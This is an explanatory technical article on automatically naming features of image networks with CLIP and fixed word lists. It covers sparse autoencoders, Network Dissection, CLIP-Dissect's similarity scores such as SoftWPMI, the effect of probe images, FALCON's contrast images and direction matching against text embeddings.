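# Naming unannotated neural-network features with CLIP and a fixed vocabulary of human attributes

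## Unnamed features and what CLIP can compare

A neural network that learns from images develops internal units that respond to some pictures and not to others. Most of these units have no names, because training doesn't specify what any of them should represent. Some automatic feature-naming methods use CLIP, a model that scores how well a piece of text fits an image. The researcher fixes a list of words in advance, and the word that CLIP scores highest becomes the candidate name.

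Zaigrajew, Baniecki and Biecek (2025) give a typical example in *Interpreting CLIP with Hierarchical Sparse Autoencoders*. They trained a network with several thousand units on CC3M, a collection of captioned web images, without using attribute labels. One unit, number 3552, responds most strongly to pictures of people smiling and also responds to captions such as "portrait of a smiling boy". The unit has only a number until someone inspects it. They named it by comparing it with a list of words, where the best match was "smile", with a similarity of 0.59 out of a maximum of 1.

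Such a unit is called a feature. *Position* (2025), a paper on the uses of sparse autoencoders, defines a feature as one dimension of a layer's output vector, and calls a feature "interpretable" only if its value tracks a single concept. Researchers also use "feature" for a channel of a convolutional network, which produces a grid of activations across the image, and for a direction, which is a weighted mixture of many neurons.

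Only the output units of a classifier come with names, since each corresponds to a class in the labels. Training adjusts the earlier units in whatever way lowers the final error, and useful intermediate detectors can form as a result. In *Network Dissection*, Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017) found a unit that detects table lamps in a network whose labels were only kinds of places, and a bicycle-wheel unit in a network that classified whole objects. Face recognition networks learn to tell people apart, but in *SCOUT*, Todorov, Rot and colleagues (2026) found features for baldness, smiling and eyeglasses in the vectors these networks store for a face.

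### Sparse autoencoders

Single neurons are often hard to name because many are polysemantic, meaning they respond to several unrelated things that no one word covers. *Steering CLIP's vision transformer with sparse autoencoders* (2025) illustrates this with the images that activate each unit most. The network's own units respond to a mixture, while a feature from a sparse autoencoder (SAE) picks out blond hair in CelebA, a dataset of celebrity photographs. Because these examples were selected, they show that cleaner features exist but not how common they are.

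An SAE is a small network that takes a vector x from the network under study and rewrites it in two steps. The encoder turns x into a longer list of activations z, and the decoder turns z back into an approximation x̂:

z = ReLU(E x + b)

x̂ = D z + c

E and D are matrices, b and c are vectors of constants, and ReLU sets every negative number to zero. Training chooses all four so as to make this loss small, in the form that Olson, Hinck and colleagues (2025), in *Probing the Representational Power of Sparse Autoencoders in Vision Models*, use:

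loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σ |zᵢ|

The first term is the reconstruction error, and the second is a penalty on activity, weighted by λ. The penalty favours descriptions that use a few active features over those that spread an image across thousands of small activations. This in turn favours features that capture something recurring across many images. Each column of D is a dictionary vector, which one feature adds to the reconstruction when it is active. Some naming methods derive the feature's name from this vector. Neither term of the loss involves words or attributes, so training leaves the features unnamed.

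Raising the weight λ makes the activations sparser but the reconstruction less accurate. When Zaigrajew and colleagues raised it from 0.001 to 0.003, the share of zero activations rose from 55 to 65 per cent, and the share of variance missed by the reconstruction doubled from 0.2 to 0.4 per cent. The penalty also shrinks the activations that remain. TopK SAEs avoid this by dropping the penalty and keeping only the k largest activations for each input. Todorov and colleagues use a variant that applies the limit across a batch of inputs. Their SAE expands a face vector of 512 numbers into 8,192 features, of which about 32 are active at a time.

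*Discover-then-Name* (Rao, Mahajan and colleagues, 2024) points out that sparsity does not guarantee meaning, although many of the features it examined were readable. Olson and colleagues measured one kind of meaning. They trained SAEs on DINOv2, an image encoder that learns without labels, and looked for features whose activating ImageNet classes make up a whole higher category, such as whales or woodwind instruments. Of 491,520 SAE features, 479 did so almost completely, compared with 6 of the same number of random vectors and none of the encoder's 61,440 original units. The SAE features did much better than the original units, but only about one in a thousand met the criterion. The test also cannot detect attributes like "striped" or "smiling", which cut across object categories, so it probably understates how many features a person could name.

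### How CLIP compares an image with a text

CLIP stands for Contrastive Language-Image Pre-training. Radford, Kim and colleagues at OpenAI trained the original on 400 million image-text pairs from the internet, as described in *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* (2021). To cover a wide range of subjects, they searched for pairs whose text contained one of 500,000 queries. The list of queries began with every word that occurred at least 100 times in the English Wikipedia.

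CLIP has two encoders, one for images and one for texts, which produce vectors of the same length, called embeddings. It scores an image-text pair by the cosine of the angle between their embeddings. Training uses batches of 32,768 pairs, so each batch has about a billion possible combinations of an image and a text, of which only 32,768 are real pairs. For each image, the loss turns the similarities with all the texts in the batch into probabilities and penalises a low probability for the true text. It does the same for each text against all the images, and averages the two results. Over many batches, this moves the embeddings of matching pairs closer together and those of other pairs further apart. CLIP learns to represent attributes such as "smiling" from captions that mention them, without being given a list of attributes.

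The same comparison gives a classifier for any set of labels, without further training, which is why Radford and colleagues call the procedure zero-shot classification. The user supplies M texts, CLIP embeds them, and the probability of text m for an image is a softmax over the list:

p(m) = exp(s · cos(I, Tₘ)) / Σⱼ exp(s · cos(I, Tⱼ))

I is the image embedding, Tₘ the embedding of text m, and s a scale that CLIP learns in training, capped at 100. A high scale turns small differences in cosine into large differences in probability. Suppose the list contains only "smiling" and "frowning", and their cosines with a photograph are 0.28 and 0.25 (invented numbers). At a scale of 100, the gap of 0.03 becomes 3 in the exponent, and "smiling" receives a probability of about 95 per cent. The probabilities always add up to one over the list, so some text comes first even when none fits, and adding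 a text lowers the probability of all the others.

The wording of a label also affects how well CLIP matches it to images. Captions are usually sentences, so a single word is an unusual input. Radford and colleagues gained 1.3 percentage points of accuracy on ImageNet by writing "A photo of a {label}." instead of the label alone. A single word can also be ambiguous. "Boxer" is a breed of dog in one of their datasets, but the text encoder can't distinguish it from the athlete when given only the word.

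Researchers in 2026 can choose among several models of this type. The original CLIP remains common for naming features. *Decomposing multimodal embedding spaces with group-sparse autoencoders* (2026) and *Contrastive Semantic Projection* (2026) both use the base-size version, and Todorov and colleagues use the large one. Newer alternatives include SigLIP 2, MetaCLIP 2 and the very large EVA-CLIP 18B, and *More Than Meets the Eye* (2026) benchmarks all three. According to *The Spatial Blindspot of Vision-Language Models* (2026), SigLIP replaces the softmax in training with a sigmoid for each image-text pair, which makes each pair a separate yes-or-no decision. SigLIP 2 adds training objectives that help it locate objects. MetaCLIP mainly changes the data, which its developers rebuilt with a systematic filter, according to *Guiding Diffusion-based Reconstruction with Contrastive Signals for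 Balanced Visual Representation* (2026). MetaCLIP 2 extends the collection to many languages.

Newer encoders are not always better. *A Strong Baseline for Evaluating Vision Encoders in Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026) ranks encoders by how well a language model answers questions about images when using them. A "huge" MetaCLIP ranks 17th, two places above a MetaCLIP 2 of the same size that takes larger images. The order may not be the same for naming features, which is a different task. Replacing the encoder can also break methods that depend on CLIP's inner layers. In *The Metagame of Interpretability and Meta-Attributions* (2026), an explanation technique designed on a small CLIP gave unreadable results on a MetaCLIP 2 with two billion parameters. Naming methods that need only the final embeddings are less likely to have this problem.

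### Network Dissection and its annotated images

Researchers had automated feature naming before CLIP existed. Bau and colleagues began by assembling Broden, a dataset that merges five earlier collections and marks where each concept appears, mostly pixel by pixel. Its labels cover 468 kinds of scene, 584 objects, 234 object parts, 32 materials, 47 textures and 11 colours.

Their method treats a convolutional unit as though it were an attempt to outline a concept. It runs every Broden image through the network and records the unit's activation map. It then finds the threshold that only the top 0.5 per cent of activations exceed, enlarges each map to the size of the annotation, and keeps the area above the threshold as the unit's mask M. For each concept, with annotated area L, the score is intersection over union, summed over the images:

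IoU = Σ |M ∩ L| / Σ |M ∪ L|

A unit counts as a detector of a concept if the score exceeds 0.04, and the highest-scoring concept becomes its label. A low cutoff is reasonable because the masks are tiny. If a concept covers 5 per cent of all positions and the unit's mask lies wholly inside it, the score is only 0.1. Bau and colleagues report that changing the cutoff affects the number of detectors but not the ranking of networks.

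They also checked whether it makes sense to name single units. If any mixture of units were as easy to interpret as a single unit, a unit's name would explain little about how the network organises its information. They randomly rotated the representation of one layer, which blends the units together but preserves all the information, and the number of distinct concepts with a matching unit fell by 80 per cent.

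For the units that people had found interpretable in the last convolutional layer of a scene classifier, human raters accepted 71 per cent of the automatic names and 91 per cent of the names written by people. In the first layer, the figures were 37 and 82 per cent. Bau and colleagues attribute the poor result in the first layer to the vocabulary, because Broden's colours and textures could describe only a minority of those units well. More generally, *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection* (2017), the extended version of the work, acknowledges that a unit which matches a perfectly understandable concept will score badly if Broden lacks that concept.

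Adding a missing concept meant outlining it by hand in many images. A later version of the method used a segmentation model to do this, but that model had to be trained on dense labels and could outline only the concepts in them. *CLIP-Dissect* (Oikarinen and Weng, 2022) uses CLIP to score each probe image against each word, so the probe images (the images shown to the network to see what activates a feature) need no labels. Adding a candidate word takes only one pass through the text encoder.

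Oikarinen and Weng describe the resulting concepts as unrestricted. The list can be any collection of words, but the name must still come from the list. A drawback of the change is that CLIP's score comes from another trained network and ordinarily applies to the whole image, whereas Broden's masks record what human annotators saw and where. A feature that responds to the mouth and one that responds to the entire face are therefore compared with the same score for "smiling".

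### Four choices in every naming procedure

Naming a feature requires choosing the evidence about it, the candidate words, a way to score each word against the evidence, and a criterion for accepting a score. With CLIP, the evidence is usually either the feature's activations or its vector. Activation matching compares the feature's activations on probe images with CLIP's scores for each word on the same images. Direction matching compares the feature's vector with the text embeddings of the words. The table compares three procedures.

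| Choice | Bau and colleagues | Rao and colleagues | Todorov and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evidence | Areas of strongest activation in each image | The feature's dictionary vector | Whether the feature is active on images with and without an attribute |
| Vocabulary | Concepts annotated in Broden | 20,000 most frequent English words | Attributes that the user describes, one at a time |
| Matching score | Intersection over union | Cosine similarity with the word's text embedding | Difference between two rates of activation |
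| Acceptance | Score above 0.04 | The closest word always becomes the name | At least 80 per cent agreement with CLIP |

Unlike the other two procedures, that of Todorov and colleagues starts with an attribute and searches for a feature that represents it. For "bald", CLIP scores the face images in a large training collection using three descriptions that fit the attribute ("bald person", "hairless head", "visible scalp") and three that contradict it, such as "thick hair". The 1,024 highest-scoring images form the bald group, and the 1,024 lowest-scoring form the comparison group. Each feature's selectivity is the share of the bald group on which it is active minus the share of the comparison group on which it is active. A feature active on 90 per cent of the bald group and 10 per cent of the comparison group would score 0.8.

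A highly selective feature may still respond mainly to something else, because selectivity compares only the two extremes. For each of the ten most selective features, Todorov and colleagues therefore collect the 10,000 images that activate it most, no two of the same person. They count how many of these images CLIP classifies as bald and discard the feature if fewer than 80 per cent are.

This second check uses the same CLIP scores that sorted the images, so it can expose a feature that responds to many things besides baldness, but not an error in how CLIP scores baldness. If CLIP scored shaved heads or high foreheads as bald, a feature for those would pass at 80 per cent and receive the wrong name. Todorov and colleagues then strengthen each chosen feature in a face's vector, reconstruct the face and measure whether it looks balder, using descriptions they had held back. The new descriptions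 guard against a result that depends on one phrase, but CLIP still scores the reconstructed faces.

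## Matching a feature's activations with CLIP's image scores

Todorov and colleagues start from an attribute, whereas CLIP-Dissect, Oikarinen and Weng's method, starts from a feature and compares it with every word on a list. It takes as input the network under study, a set of N probe images and a list of M words. In most of Oikarinen and Weng's experiments, the list contains the 20,000 most common English words, and the probe images come from ImageNet's validation set, sometimes with the Broden images added.

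1. CLIP embeds every probe image and every word. The product of image embedding Iᵢ and word embedding Tₘ goes into row i and column m of a matrix P. For embeddings of length one, this product is the cosine similarity.
2. The network under study processes the same images, and the researcher records the activation of feature k on each. For a convolutional channel, CLIP-Dissect averages the grid of activations into one number per image. The N numbers form the feature's activation vector qₖ.
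3. A similarity score compares qₖ with each column of P. The word with the highest score becomes the name.

The method compares the two models only through their outputs on the same images, so the network under study doesn't need to share a vector space with CLIP. It works for any feature that yields one number per image. It is also fast, because P is the same for every feature and only has to be computed once. Oikarinen and Weng named all the channels in five layers of ResNet-50, a common convolutional network, in under four minutes, while Network Dissection took more than four hours on the same hardware.

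This speed makes it practical to name the features of whole networks. Dorszewski, Tětková and colleagues (2025), in *From Colors to Classes*, applied CLIP-Dissect to all twelve layers of four vision transformers, using 113,305 probe images. After dropping features that scored below their layer's average, they found mostly colour words in the first layers and many more names of objects, animals and plants in the last ones. CLIP-Dissect can give several features the same name, and it named 19 features "green" in the first layer of one network.

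### Cosine, rank reorder and WPMI

The choice of similarity score in step 3 matters a great deal. Oikarinen and Weng compare four scores, of which cosine similarity is the simplest:

cos(m, k) = (Pₘ · qₖ) / (‖Pₘ‖ ‖qₖ‖)

Pₘ is column m of P. The two vectors here have one entry per probe image, unlike the vectors in CLIP's own use of the cosine. Cosine similarity performs badly, and Oikarinen and Weng think this is probably because it gives too much weight to images that barely activate the feature.

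An example with invented numbers shows how this can happen. Suppose a feature has an activation of 10 on ten striped images, 1 on 495 outdoor scenes and 0 on 495 indoor scenes. CLIP's score for "striped" is 0.30 on the striped images and 0.20 on everything else. Its score for "outdoor" is 0.20 on the striped images, 0.24 on the outdoor scenes and 0.16 on the indoor scenes. A person looking at the strongest activations would choose "striped", but the cosine is higher for "outdoor" (0.56) than for "striped" (0.52) because the 495 weak activations together outweigh the ten strong ones.

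Rank reorder ignores the size of CLIP's scores and uses only their order. It rearranges the feature's activations so that the largest goes to the image with CLIP's highest score for the word, the next largest to the image with the next highest score, and so on. The result is a vector q′ₖ, and the score is

rank reorder(m, k) = −‖q′ₖ − qₖ‖ₚ

If CLIP and the feature rank the images in the same order, no activation changes place and the score is zero, its maximum. Oikarinen and Weng use only the 5 per cent of images that activate the feature most, and set p to 3, which gives large discrepancies more weight. For example, with activations of 9, 4 and 1, swapping the 9 and the 4 gives a score of −6.3, while swapping the 4 and the 1 gives −3.8.

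WPMI, short for weighted pointwise mutual information, asks how much better a word fits this feature's top images than it fits the top images of other features. It first uses CLIP as a zero-shot classifier over the whole word list, with a constant a in place of the learned scale s, to obtain the probability p(tₘ | xᵢ) of word m for image i. Let Bₖ be the set of images that activate feature k most. WPMI multiplies the word's probabilities over this set and subtracts a correction for words that fit almost anything:

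p(tₘ | Bₖ) = Π p(tₘ | xᵢ), over the images in Bₖ

WPMI(m, k) = log p(tₘ | Bₖ) − λ log p(tₘ)

The term p(tₘ) represents how well the word fits a random set of images. Oikarinen and Weng estimate it by averaging the same product over every feature in the layer. For WPMI, they use 28 images, a = 2 and λ = 0.6.

The table works through an invented case with three top images, a list of three words and λ = 1.

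| Word | CLIP's probabilities on the three images | Product | Average product over the layer's features | Logarithm of the ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| smiling | 0.30, 0.40, 0.35 | 0.042 | 0.005 | 2.13 |
| person | 0.50, 0.55, 0.60 | 0.165 | 0.15 | 0.10 |
| blond | 0.20, 0.05, 0.05 | 0.0005 | 0.002 | −1.39 |

Ranked by the products alone, "person" comes first, because CLIP scores it highest on all three images. But "person" fits the layer's other features almost as well, so the correction removes nearly all of its advantage. "Smiling" fits this feature more than eight times as well as it fits the average feature, so it becomes the name. The weight λ controls how much of the correction applies. In this example, "person" would stay first with any λ below about 0.4.

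The correction makes a feature's name depend on the rest of its layer. Suppose the same feature belonged to a face network with many smile features, and the average product for "smiling" were 0.05 instead of 0.005. The logarithm for "smiling" would fall to −0.17 and "person" would come first, even though the feature and its top images had not changed. The correction therefore lowers the scores of attributes that many features share.

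### How SoftWPMI handles uncertain examples

WPMI requires a fixed number of top images, but the right number probably differs between features. For example, a probe set may contain hundreds of smiling faces but only a few people with eyepatches. SoftWPMI instead gives each image a probability of belonging to the top set.

The derivation starts by rewriting the product so that it runs over all the probe images. Let Xᵢ equal 1 if image i belongs to Bₖ and 0 if it doesn't. Then

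p(tₘ | Bₖ) = Πᵢ p(tₘ | xᵢ)^Xᵢ

An image outside the set contributes a factor of 1, because any positive number to the power of zero is 1. Now suppose that image i belongs to the set with probability πᵢ. The expected value of its factor is

πᵢ p(tₘ | xᵢ) + (1 − πᵢ) · 1 = 1 + πᵢ (p(tₘ | xᵢ) − 1)

If the memberships are independent, the expected value of the whole product is the product of these expected values. Taking the logarithm turns it into a sum, and subtracting the correction gives the full score:

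SoftWPMI(m, k) = Σᵢ log[1 + πᵢ (p(tₘ | xᵢ) − 1)] − λ log p(tₘ)

Here p(tₘ) is the average of the softened product over the layer's features. If every πᵢ is 0 or 1, the formula reduces to WPMI. The independence assumption is a convenience. Membership actually depends on an image's rank, so if the 50th image belongs to the set, the 10th should too.

Oikarinen and Weng set πᵢ by activation rank. It falls linearly from 0.998 for the most activating image to 0.97 for the 100th, and is zero for all others. They set a to 10 and λ to 1.

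The small decline from 0.998 to 0.97 has a large effect because an image's factor can't fall below 1 − πᵢ, and this floor rises fifteenfold, from 0.002 to 0.03. If CLIP gives one word a probability of 0.01 and another 0.001, the first word's factor is about four times as large on the most activating image, but only about 1.3 times as large on the 100th. Top images therefore carry much more weight. The floor also prevents a single image where CLIP completely misses the attribute from ruining the right word's score.

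The low value of a also has a moderating effect. When a is 10, a cosine gap of 0.03 between two words multiplies the ratio of their probabilities by 1.35, compared with 20 at CLIP's maximum scale. A single strong match is therefore rarely enough to make a word the name, and the word usually needs to score somewhat higher than the others on many images.

### A test with known answers

It is hard to say which score is best for most features, because no one knows their right names. The output units of a classifier are an exception, since each unit's right name is its class. Oikarinen and Weng tested the scores on the output units of a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet. They used the 1,000 class names as the word list, but did not tell the procedure which name belonged to which unit. A name counts as correct only if it is exactly the unit's class, so random guessing would be right 0.1 per cent of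 the time. The table gives the percentage of correct names for each score with different probe images.

| Score | CIFAR-100 | Broden | ImageNet validation | ImageNet validation and Broden | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cosine | 8.5 | 5.7 | 15.9 | 11.4 | 10.4 |
| Rank reorder | 36.3 | 57.5 | 89.8 | 89.9 | 68.4 |
| WPMI | 23.8 | 47.1 | 87.0 | 86.9 | 61.2 |
| SoftWPMI | 46.2 | 70.5 | 95.0 | 95.4 | 76.8 |

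SoftWPMI is the most accurate with every set of probe images, and cosine is much less accurate than the other three. Soft membership helps most when the probe images are a poor fit for the network. SoftWPMI gets nearly twice as many names right as WPMI with CIFAR-100, a collection of small photographs in 100 classes, and is eight percentage points more accurate with the ImageNet validation images.

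Those images also show why the sharp cutoff is a problem. ImageNet's validation set has 50 images of each class, so even a perfect output unit has at least 50 images from other classes among its top 100. WPMI avoids them by stopping at 28, but it ignores 22 good examples. SoftWPMI includes all 100 and gives the lower-ranked ones less weight.

SoftWPMI has almost no advantage over WPMI when names get partial credit for being close in meaning to the true class. Oikarinen and Weng also named the output units from the 20,000 English words, many of which are close to a class name without matching it, and used a language model to measure how similar each name was to the true class. The average similarity was 0.453 for SoftWPMI, 0.448 for WPMI, 0.426 for rank reorder and 0.258 for cosine. Cosine therefore does poorly under both measures, but the choice between the two versions of WPMI matters less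 when the list contains many near-synonyms. Oikarinen and Weng chose the WPMI settings that worked best on the output units of ResNet-50, the same units used in the test, so accuracy on a new network might be somewhat lower.

Oikarinen and Weng also compared CLIP-Dissect with Network Dissection by naming the output units of a ResNet-18, a smaller network that classifies places. Both methods used Broden's images and concepts. Of the 267 units whose class was among the concepts, CLIP-Dissect named 58 per cent correctly and Network Dissection 44 per cent. Only Network Dissection used human annotations of the images, so CLIP's scores were good enough to replace them for this task.

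It is less clear how well the test measures the method's accuracy on hidden features. Kopf, Bommer and colleagues (2024) note in *CoSy* that it covers only output units and fixed labels. *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (2025), which compares many similarity scores, warns that output units may differ systematically from hidden ones and advises against relying too heavily on such results. Training pushes an output unit to respond to one class and ignore the others, while a hidden feature may respond to several things. An output unit's correct name is also guaranteed to be on the list when the list consists of class names, whereas the best available word for a hidden feature may be wrong or only roughly right. An accuracy of 95 per cent on output units is therefore closer to an upper limit for the method than to an estimate of how often it names hidden features correctly.

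### What the probe images contribute

SoftWPMI's accuracy rises from 46 to 95 per cent when ImageNet validation images replace CIFAR-100 images, with the network, words and CLIP unchanged. The ImageNet images resemble the network's training data and contain every class. Adding the Broden images raises accuracy by only 0.4 percentage points. The kind of image evidently matters more than the number of images, once the set covers what the network has learned.

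Although the CIFAR-100 probe images include no dogs or birds, Oikarinen and Weng obtained the exact breed for 46 of 118 dog units and the exact species for 22 of 59 bird units. The images that most activated the heron units showed dolphins and dinosaurs. Network Dissection couldn't have named these units, because it can't measure a feature's overlap with a concept that is missing from the annotations.

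CLIP-Dissect can label a unit "great white heron" when its top images show dolphins, because it only compares words with each other. CLIP gives "great white heron" a low score on a picture of a dolphin, but that score may still be higher than the word's scores on the top images of other units. If the classifier and CLIP both respond to something heron-like in the same pictures, perhaps a long curved neck or a pale shape against water, the correction term in SoftWPMI can move "great white heron" to the top of the list.

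A feature's name can be correct even if its top images don't show the thing named. Someone who checked the heron unit by looking at its top images would see dolphins and probably reject a correct name. They could also accept a wrong one, since the same kind of indirect evidence gave 72 of the 118 dog units a wrong name. A researcher who wants to name an eyeglasses feature should therefore check that the probe set contains people wearing glasses. If it doesn't, the name depends on whether CLIP and the network happen to respond in the same way to whatever looks most like glasses.

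The name a feature receives also depends on the particular sample of probe images. Yan, Oikarinen and Weng (2025) measured this in *Faithful and Stable Neuron Explanations for Trustworthy Mechanistic Interpretability* by resampling the probe images 100 times with replacement. Each resample is as large as the original set, but some images appear more than once and about 37 per cent are missing. They ran CLIP-Dissect on each resample and counted how often a feature received its most frequent name.

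| Network | Share of runs with the most frequent name | Average number of names needed to cover 90 per cent of runs |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 66.9% | 3.1 |
| ViT-B/16 (a vision transformer) | 51.2% | 5.9 |
| ConvNeXt-Base (a newer convolutional network) | 53.7% | 5.6 |

For the two newer networks, even the most frequent name comes up in only about half of the runs. Some of these name changes are harmless. In a separate comparison of probe sets from 100 to 50,000 images, one feature was named "merchandising", "slogan" or "signage" depending on the size of the set, and all three suggest printed text. Another was named "python", "reptiles" or "sculpture", and "sculpture" has a clearly different meaning from the other two. The percentages in the table count both kinds of change equally, which makes the names look less reliable than they are.

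Yan and colleagues also derive how many probe images a score needs. They treat a word as a function that says whether an attribute is present in an image, and a feature as one that is either active or inactive. For a list of M words and N images, the measured rate of agreement between the feature and every word is, with probability 1 − δ, within

r = √( log(2M/δ) / (2N) )

of the rate over all possible images. With 20,000 words and a probability of 95 per cent, r is 0.08 for 1,000 images and 0.012 for 50,000. A longer list requires more images, but the list's length enters through a logarithm, so its effect is small.

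Rare attributes need far larger probe sets. If the score is recall, the share of images with the attribute on which the feature is active, then N counts only the images that have the attribute. If 50 of the 50,000 images show eyeglasses, r for "eyeglasses" is 0.37, which is too wide to be useful. Adding thousands of images without eyeglasses would not reduce it. Yan and colleagues have no exact formula for WPMI, but in their simulations its error shrank with the number of images at about the same rate.

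Yan and colleagues use the resampling to produce a set of candidate names instead of a single one. They add names to the set, from most to least frequent, until it accounts for 95 of the 100 runs. Because the runs can share CLIP's embeddings and the feature's activations, the procedure added only about 30 per cent to the computing time on ConvNeXt-Base. They prove a lower bound on the probability that the set contains the right word, provided that the word is on the list and beats all the others by a fixed margin.

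Both the bound and the candidate sets account only for random variation in which probe images are sampled. Resampling CIFAR-100 will never produce a dog, so a name can be perfectly stable and still reflect a gap in the probe set. If CLIP confuses two attributes, adding more images will make the wrong name more stable.

### The loss of location

CLIP-Dissect discards location from both the feature's activations and CLIP's scores. It averages a channel's grid of activations into one number, so weak activity across the whole image can outrank strong activity in one place. On a 7 by 7 grid, an activation of 10 at one position and zero elsewhere averages 0.2, while an activation of 0.3 everywhere averages 0.3. Using the maximum instead, as Oikarinen and Weng do in one comparison, would reverse this order, but CLIP's score would still cover the whole image.

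As a result, CLIP-Dissect can name an attribute after an object that often has it. In the first layer of ResNet-152, a larger relative of ResNet-50, it gave the name "zebra" to a feature that probably detects stripes, and "underwater" to one that probably detects blue. Human annotators also described the blue feature as underwater, so the top images were misleading. CLIP-Dissect missed that a third feature responded to white backgrounds, but it correctly named several colour features in the early layers, along with a feature that responds to text. Oikarinen and Weng regard the loss of spatial information as the main limitation of their method compared with earlier work.

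Adding images of striped shirts and awnings to the probe set helps with the zebra problem only if they are among the 100 images that activate the feature most, since SoftWPMI gives no weight to the rest.

Network Dissection does use location, and Yan and colleagues suggest this may be why its names were more stable on ResNet-50, where the most frequent name came up in 79 per cent of runs. Location can't be the whole explanation, because the figure was 91 per cent on the vision transformer but only 28 per cent on ConvNeXt-Base, about half of CLIP-Dissect's figure.

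Later methods try to restore information about location by showing CLIP only part of each image. *WWW* (2024) presents a method for explaining what a network detects, where and why, and lists CLIP-Dissect as explaining only what. According to Sannomiya and Hotta's *Accuracy Improvement of Neuron Concept Discovery Using CLIP with Grad-CAM-Based Attention Regions*, WWW crops the centre of the image, which may contain things unrelated to the class. They propose choosing the region with Grad-CAM, which uses gradients to find the regions that raise an activation. For a feature that responds to smiles, this would ideally give CLIP the mouth and its surroundings instead of the middle of the photograph.

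### Weakly activating images as contrast

SoftWPMI ignores everything outside the top 100 images. If a feature responds to all faces but its strongest activations happen to be on smiling ones, it can receive the same name as a feature that responds only to smiles. Kopf and colleagues point out more generally that the most activating images represent only the tail of a feature's activations. Oikarinen and Weng observed this effect in the names they gave features, which matched images from the top 0.1 per cent of activations quite well but were often only slightly related to images from the top 1 and 5 per cent. Names for colours matched images better over the wider range.

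FALCON, a method that Kalibhat, Bhardwaj and colleagues (2023), in *Identifying Interpretable Subspaces in Image Representations*, introduced, addresses this by also examining images that activate the feature weakly. It begins with the strongly activating images and uses Grad-CAM to crop each one to the region responsible. For each crop, CLIP finds the five closest captions in LAION-400M, a collection of about 400 million captioned web images. FALCON extracts nouns, verbs, adjectives and noun phrases from these captions, so its vocabulary is whatever the collection contains. It drops general words such as "photo" and scores each remaining word w:

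score(w) = (1/n) Σ (highest CLIP score among the image's captions that contain w)

The sum runs over the n cropped images, and an image contributes zero if none of its five captions contains the word. A word that appears in the captions of half the images, with a CLIP score of 0.30 each time, would score 0.15. FALCON keeps words that score above 0.08.

In a contrast image, the feature's activation must be below its average, and the rest of the representation must be similar to that of the strongly activating images. To test this similarity, Kalibhat and colleagues remove the feature from the representation vectors, average what remains over the strongly activating images, and require a dot product of at least 0.7 with this average. The contrast images therefore resemble the strongly activating images in most respects that the network represents, apart from the feature itself. FALCON extracts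 words from the contrast images in the same way, but without cropping, and removes these words from the feature's list.

One example is a feature that responds to komondors, large white dogs with corded coats. The highest-scoring words were "white" (0.37), "dog" (0.30), "shaggy" (0.29), "coat" (0.26), "komondor" (0.20) and "corded" (0.16). A method that took only the top word would have named the feature "white". The contrast images also yielded "white" and "dog", so FALCON removed both and kept the other four.

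WPMI's correction serves a similar purpose, but it lowers a word's score gradually and compares the feature with the others in its layer. FALCON removes the word altogether and uses images chosen to differ in this one feature. FALCON's comparison is more direct but depends heavily on the captions. If captions of neutral faces often included "smiling", as might happen with stock photographs, FALCON would delete the right name for a smile feature.

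Kalibhat and colleagues showed people the strongly and weakly activating images for 115 features and asked which set of words described the first group but not the second. People chose FALCON's words 86 per cent of the time. They chose words from MILAN, a captioning model trained on human descriptions of features, 13 per cent of the time, and almost never chose Network Dissection's. The question closely matches FALCON's criterion, which the other two methods weren't designed to meet. The result supports the claim that contrast images help find distinguishing words, but the test didn't compare FALCON with CLIP-Dissect.

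FALCON also names far fewer features. It names a feature only if more than ten images activate it at least 16 standard deviations above the mean of the representation. In ResNet-50 networks trained without labels, between 6 and 26 per cent of the final features met this condition, depending on the training method, compared with 0.7 per cent in a ResNet-50 trained with labels. Some of the features that passed still had top images with nothing obvious in common.

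For these, Kalibhat and colleagues looked at images that strongly activate two or more features together. In DINO, a network trained without labels, feature 763 responded to both fly agaric mushrooms and underwater corals, and feature 1927 to both rockets and morel mushrooms. Images that activated both features showed only morel-like textures, and FALCON could name the pair. Images that activated features 763 and 1007 together showed coral reefs instead. A name found this way describes the combination, and feature 763 alone still has no name that fits.

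## Matching a feature's direction with text embeddings

Direction matching compares a feature's vector with the words' text embeddings. It needs no probe images, so a feature always gets the same name from the same word list. The comparison makes sense only if the feature's vector lies in the same space as the text embeddings.

Rao and colleagues meet this condition by training an SAE on CLIP's final image embeddings. In their main experiments, an embedding has 1,024 numbers and the SAE has 8,192 features. Each dictionary vector also has 1,024 numbers, as does each text embedding. The naming rule is

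name(k) = the word m with the highest cos(dₖ, Tₘ)

Here dₖ is the dictionary vector of feature k and Tₘ is the text embedding of word m. With 20,000 words, naming every feature takes about 164 million cosines, which a single matrix multiplication can compute.

The formula for this rule in *Discover-then-Name* mistakenly uses "argmin", which would select the word with the lowest cosine similarity, the worst match. The paper's text and overview figure both describe the highest cosine, and Zaigrajew and colleagues write the same rule with "argmax". The error may have come from cosine distance, 1 − cos, for which the minimum would be correct.

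Rao and colleagues point out that the rule amounts to reconstructing an embedding from one feature alone and finding the closest word. No real photograph has such an embedding. In one of Zaigrajew and colleagues' SAEs, an ImageNet image activates about 1,050 of the 6,144 features on average. The rule therefore names what a feature contributes to an embedding, and it works only if that contribution resembles a word's embedding.

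### Why an image feature can resemble a word

Rao and colleagues found it surprising that dictionary vectors align with words, since the SAE never sees any text. Part of the explanation lies in how CLIP learns its text embeddings. Nguyen, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *Provable Cross-Modal Transfer of Hierarchical Concept Structure in CLIP Embeddings*, analyse a simplified model in which the image embeddings stay fixed and only the text embeddings change. With a linear version of the contrastive loss, the best text embedding for a word points roughly from the average of all images towards the average of the images that the word describes:

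Tₘ ∝ (average of the images described by m) − (average of all images)

A dictionary vector can point in the same direction. An SAE reconstructs an embedding as c + Σ zⱼdⱼ, where c is a constant vector and zⱼ is the activation of feature j. Take the average reconstruction over smiling images and subtract the average over all images. The constant cancels, which leaves

Σ Δⱼ dⱼ

where Δⱼ is how much more active feature j is on smiling images than on images in general. If only one feature is more active on smiling images, the whole sum is a multiple of its dictionary vector. The word "smile" and the feature then point in the same direction, even though CLIP learned one from captions and the SAE learned the other from images alone.

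The match is weaker when attributes occur together. Suppose the dictionary vectors for smiles and portraits are perpendicular and equally long, and that Δ is 1 for the smile feature and 0.5 for the portrait feature, because people often smile when they pose. The embedding of "smile" would have a cosine of 0.89 with the smile feature and 0.45 with the portrait feature. The smile feature would probably still get the right name, but if the two attributes almost always occurred together, it would be hard to tell which word belonged to which feature.

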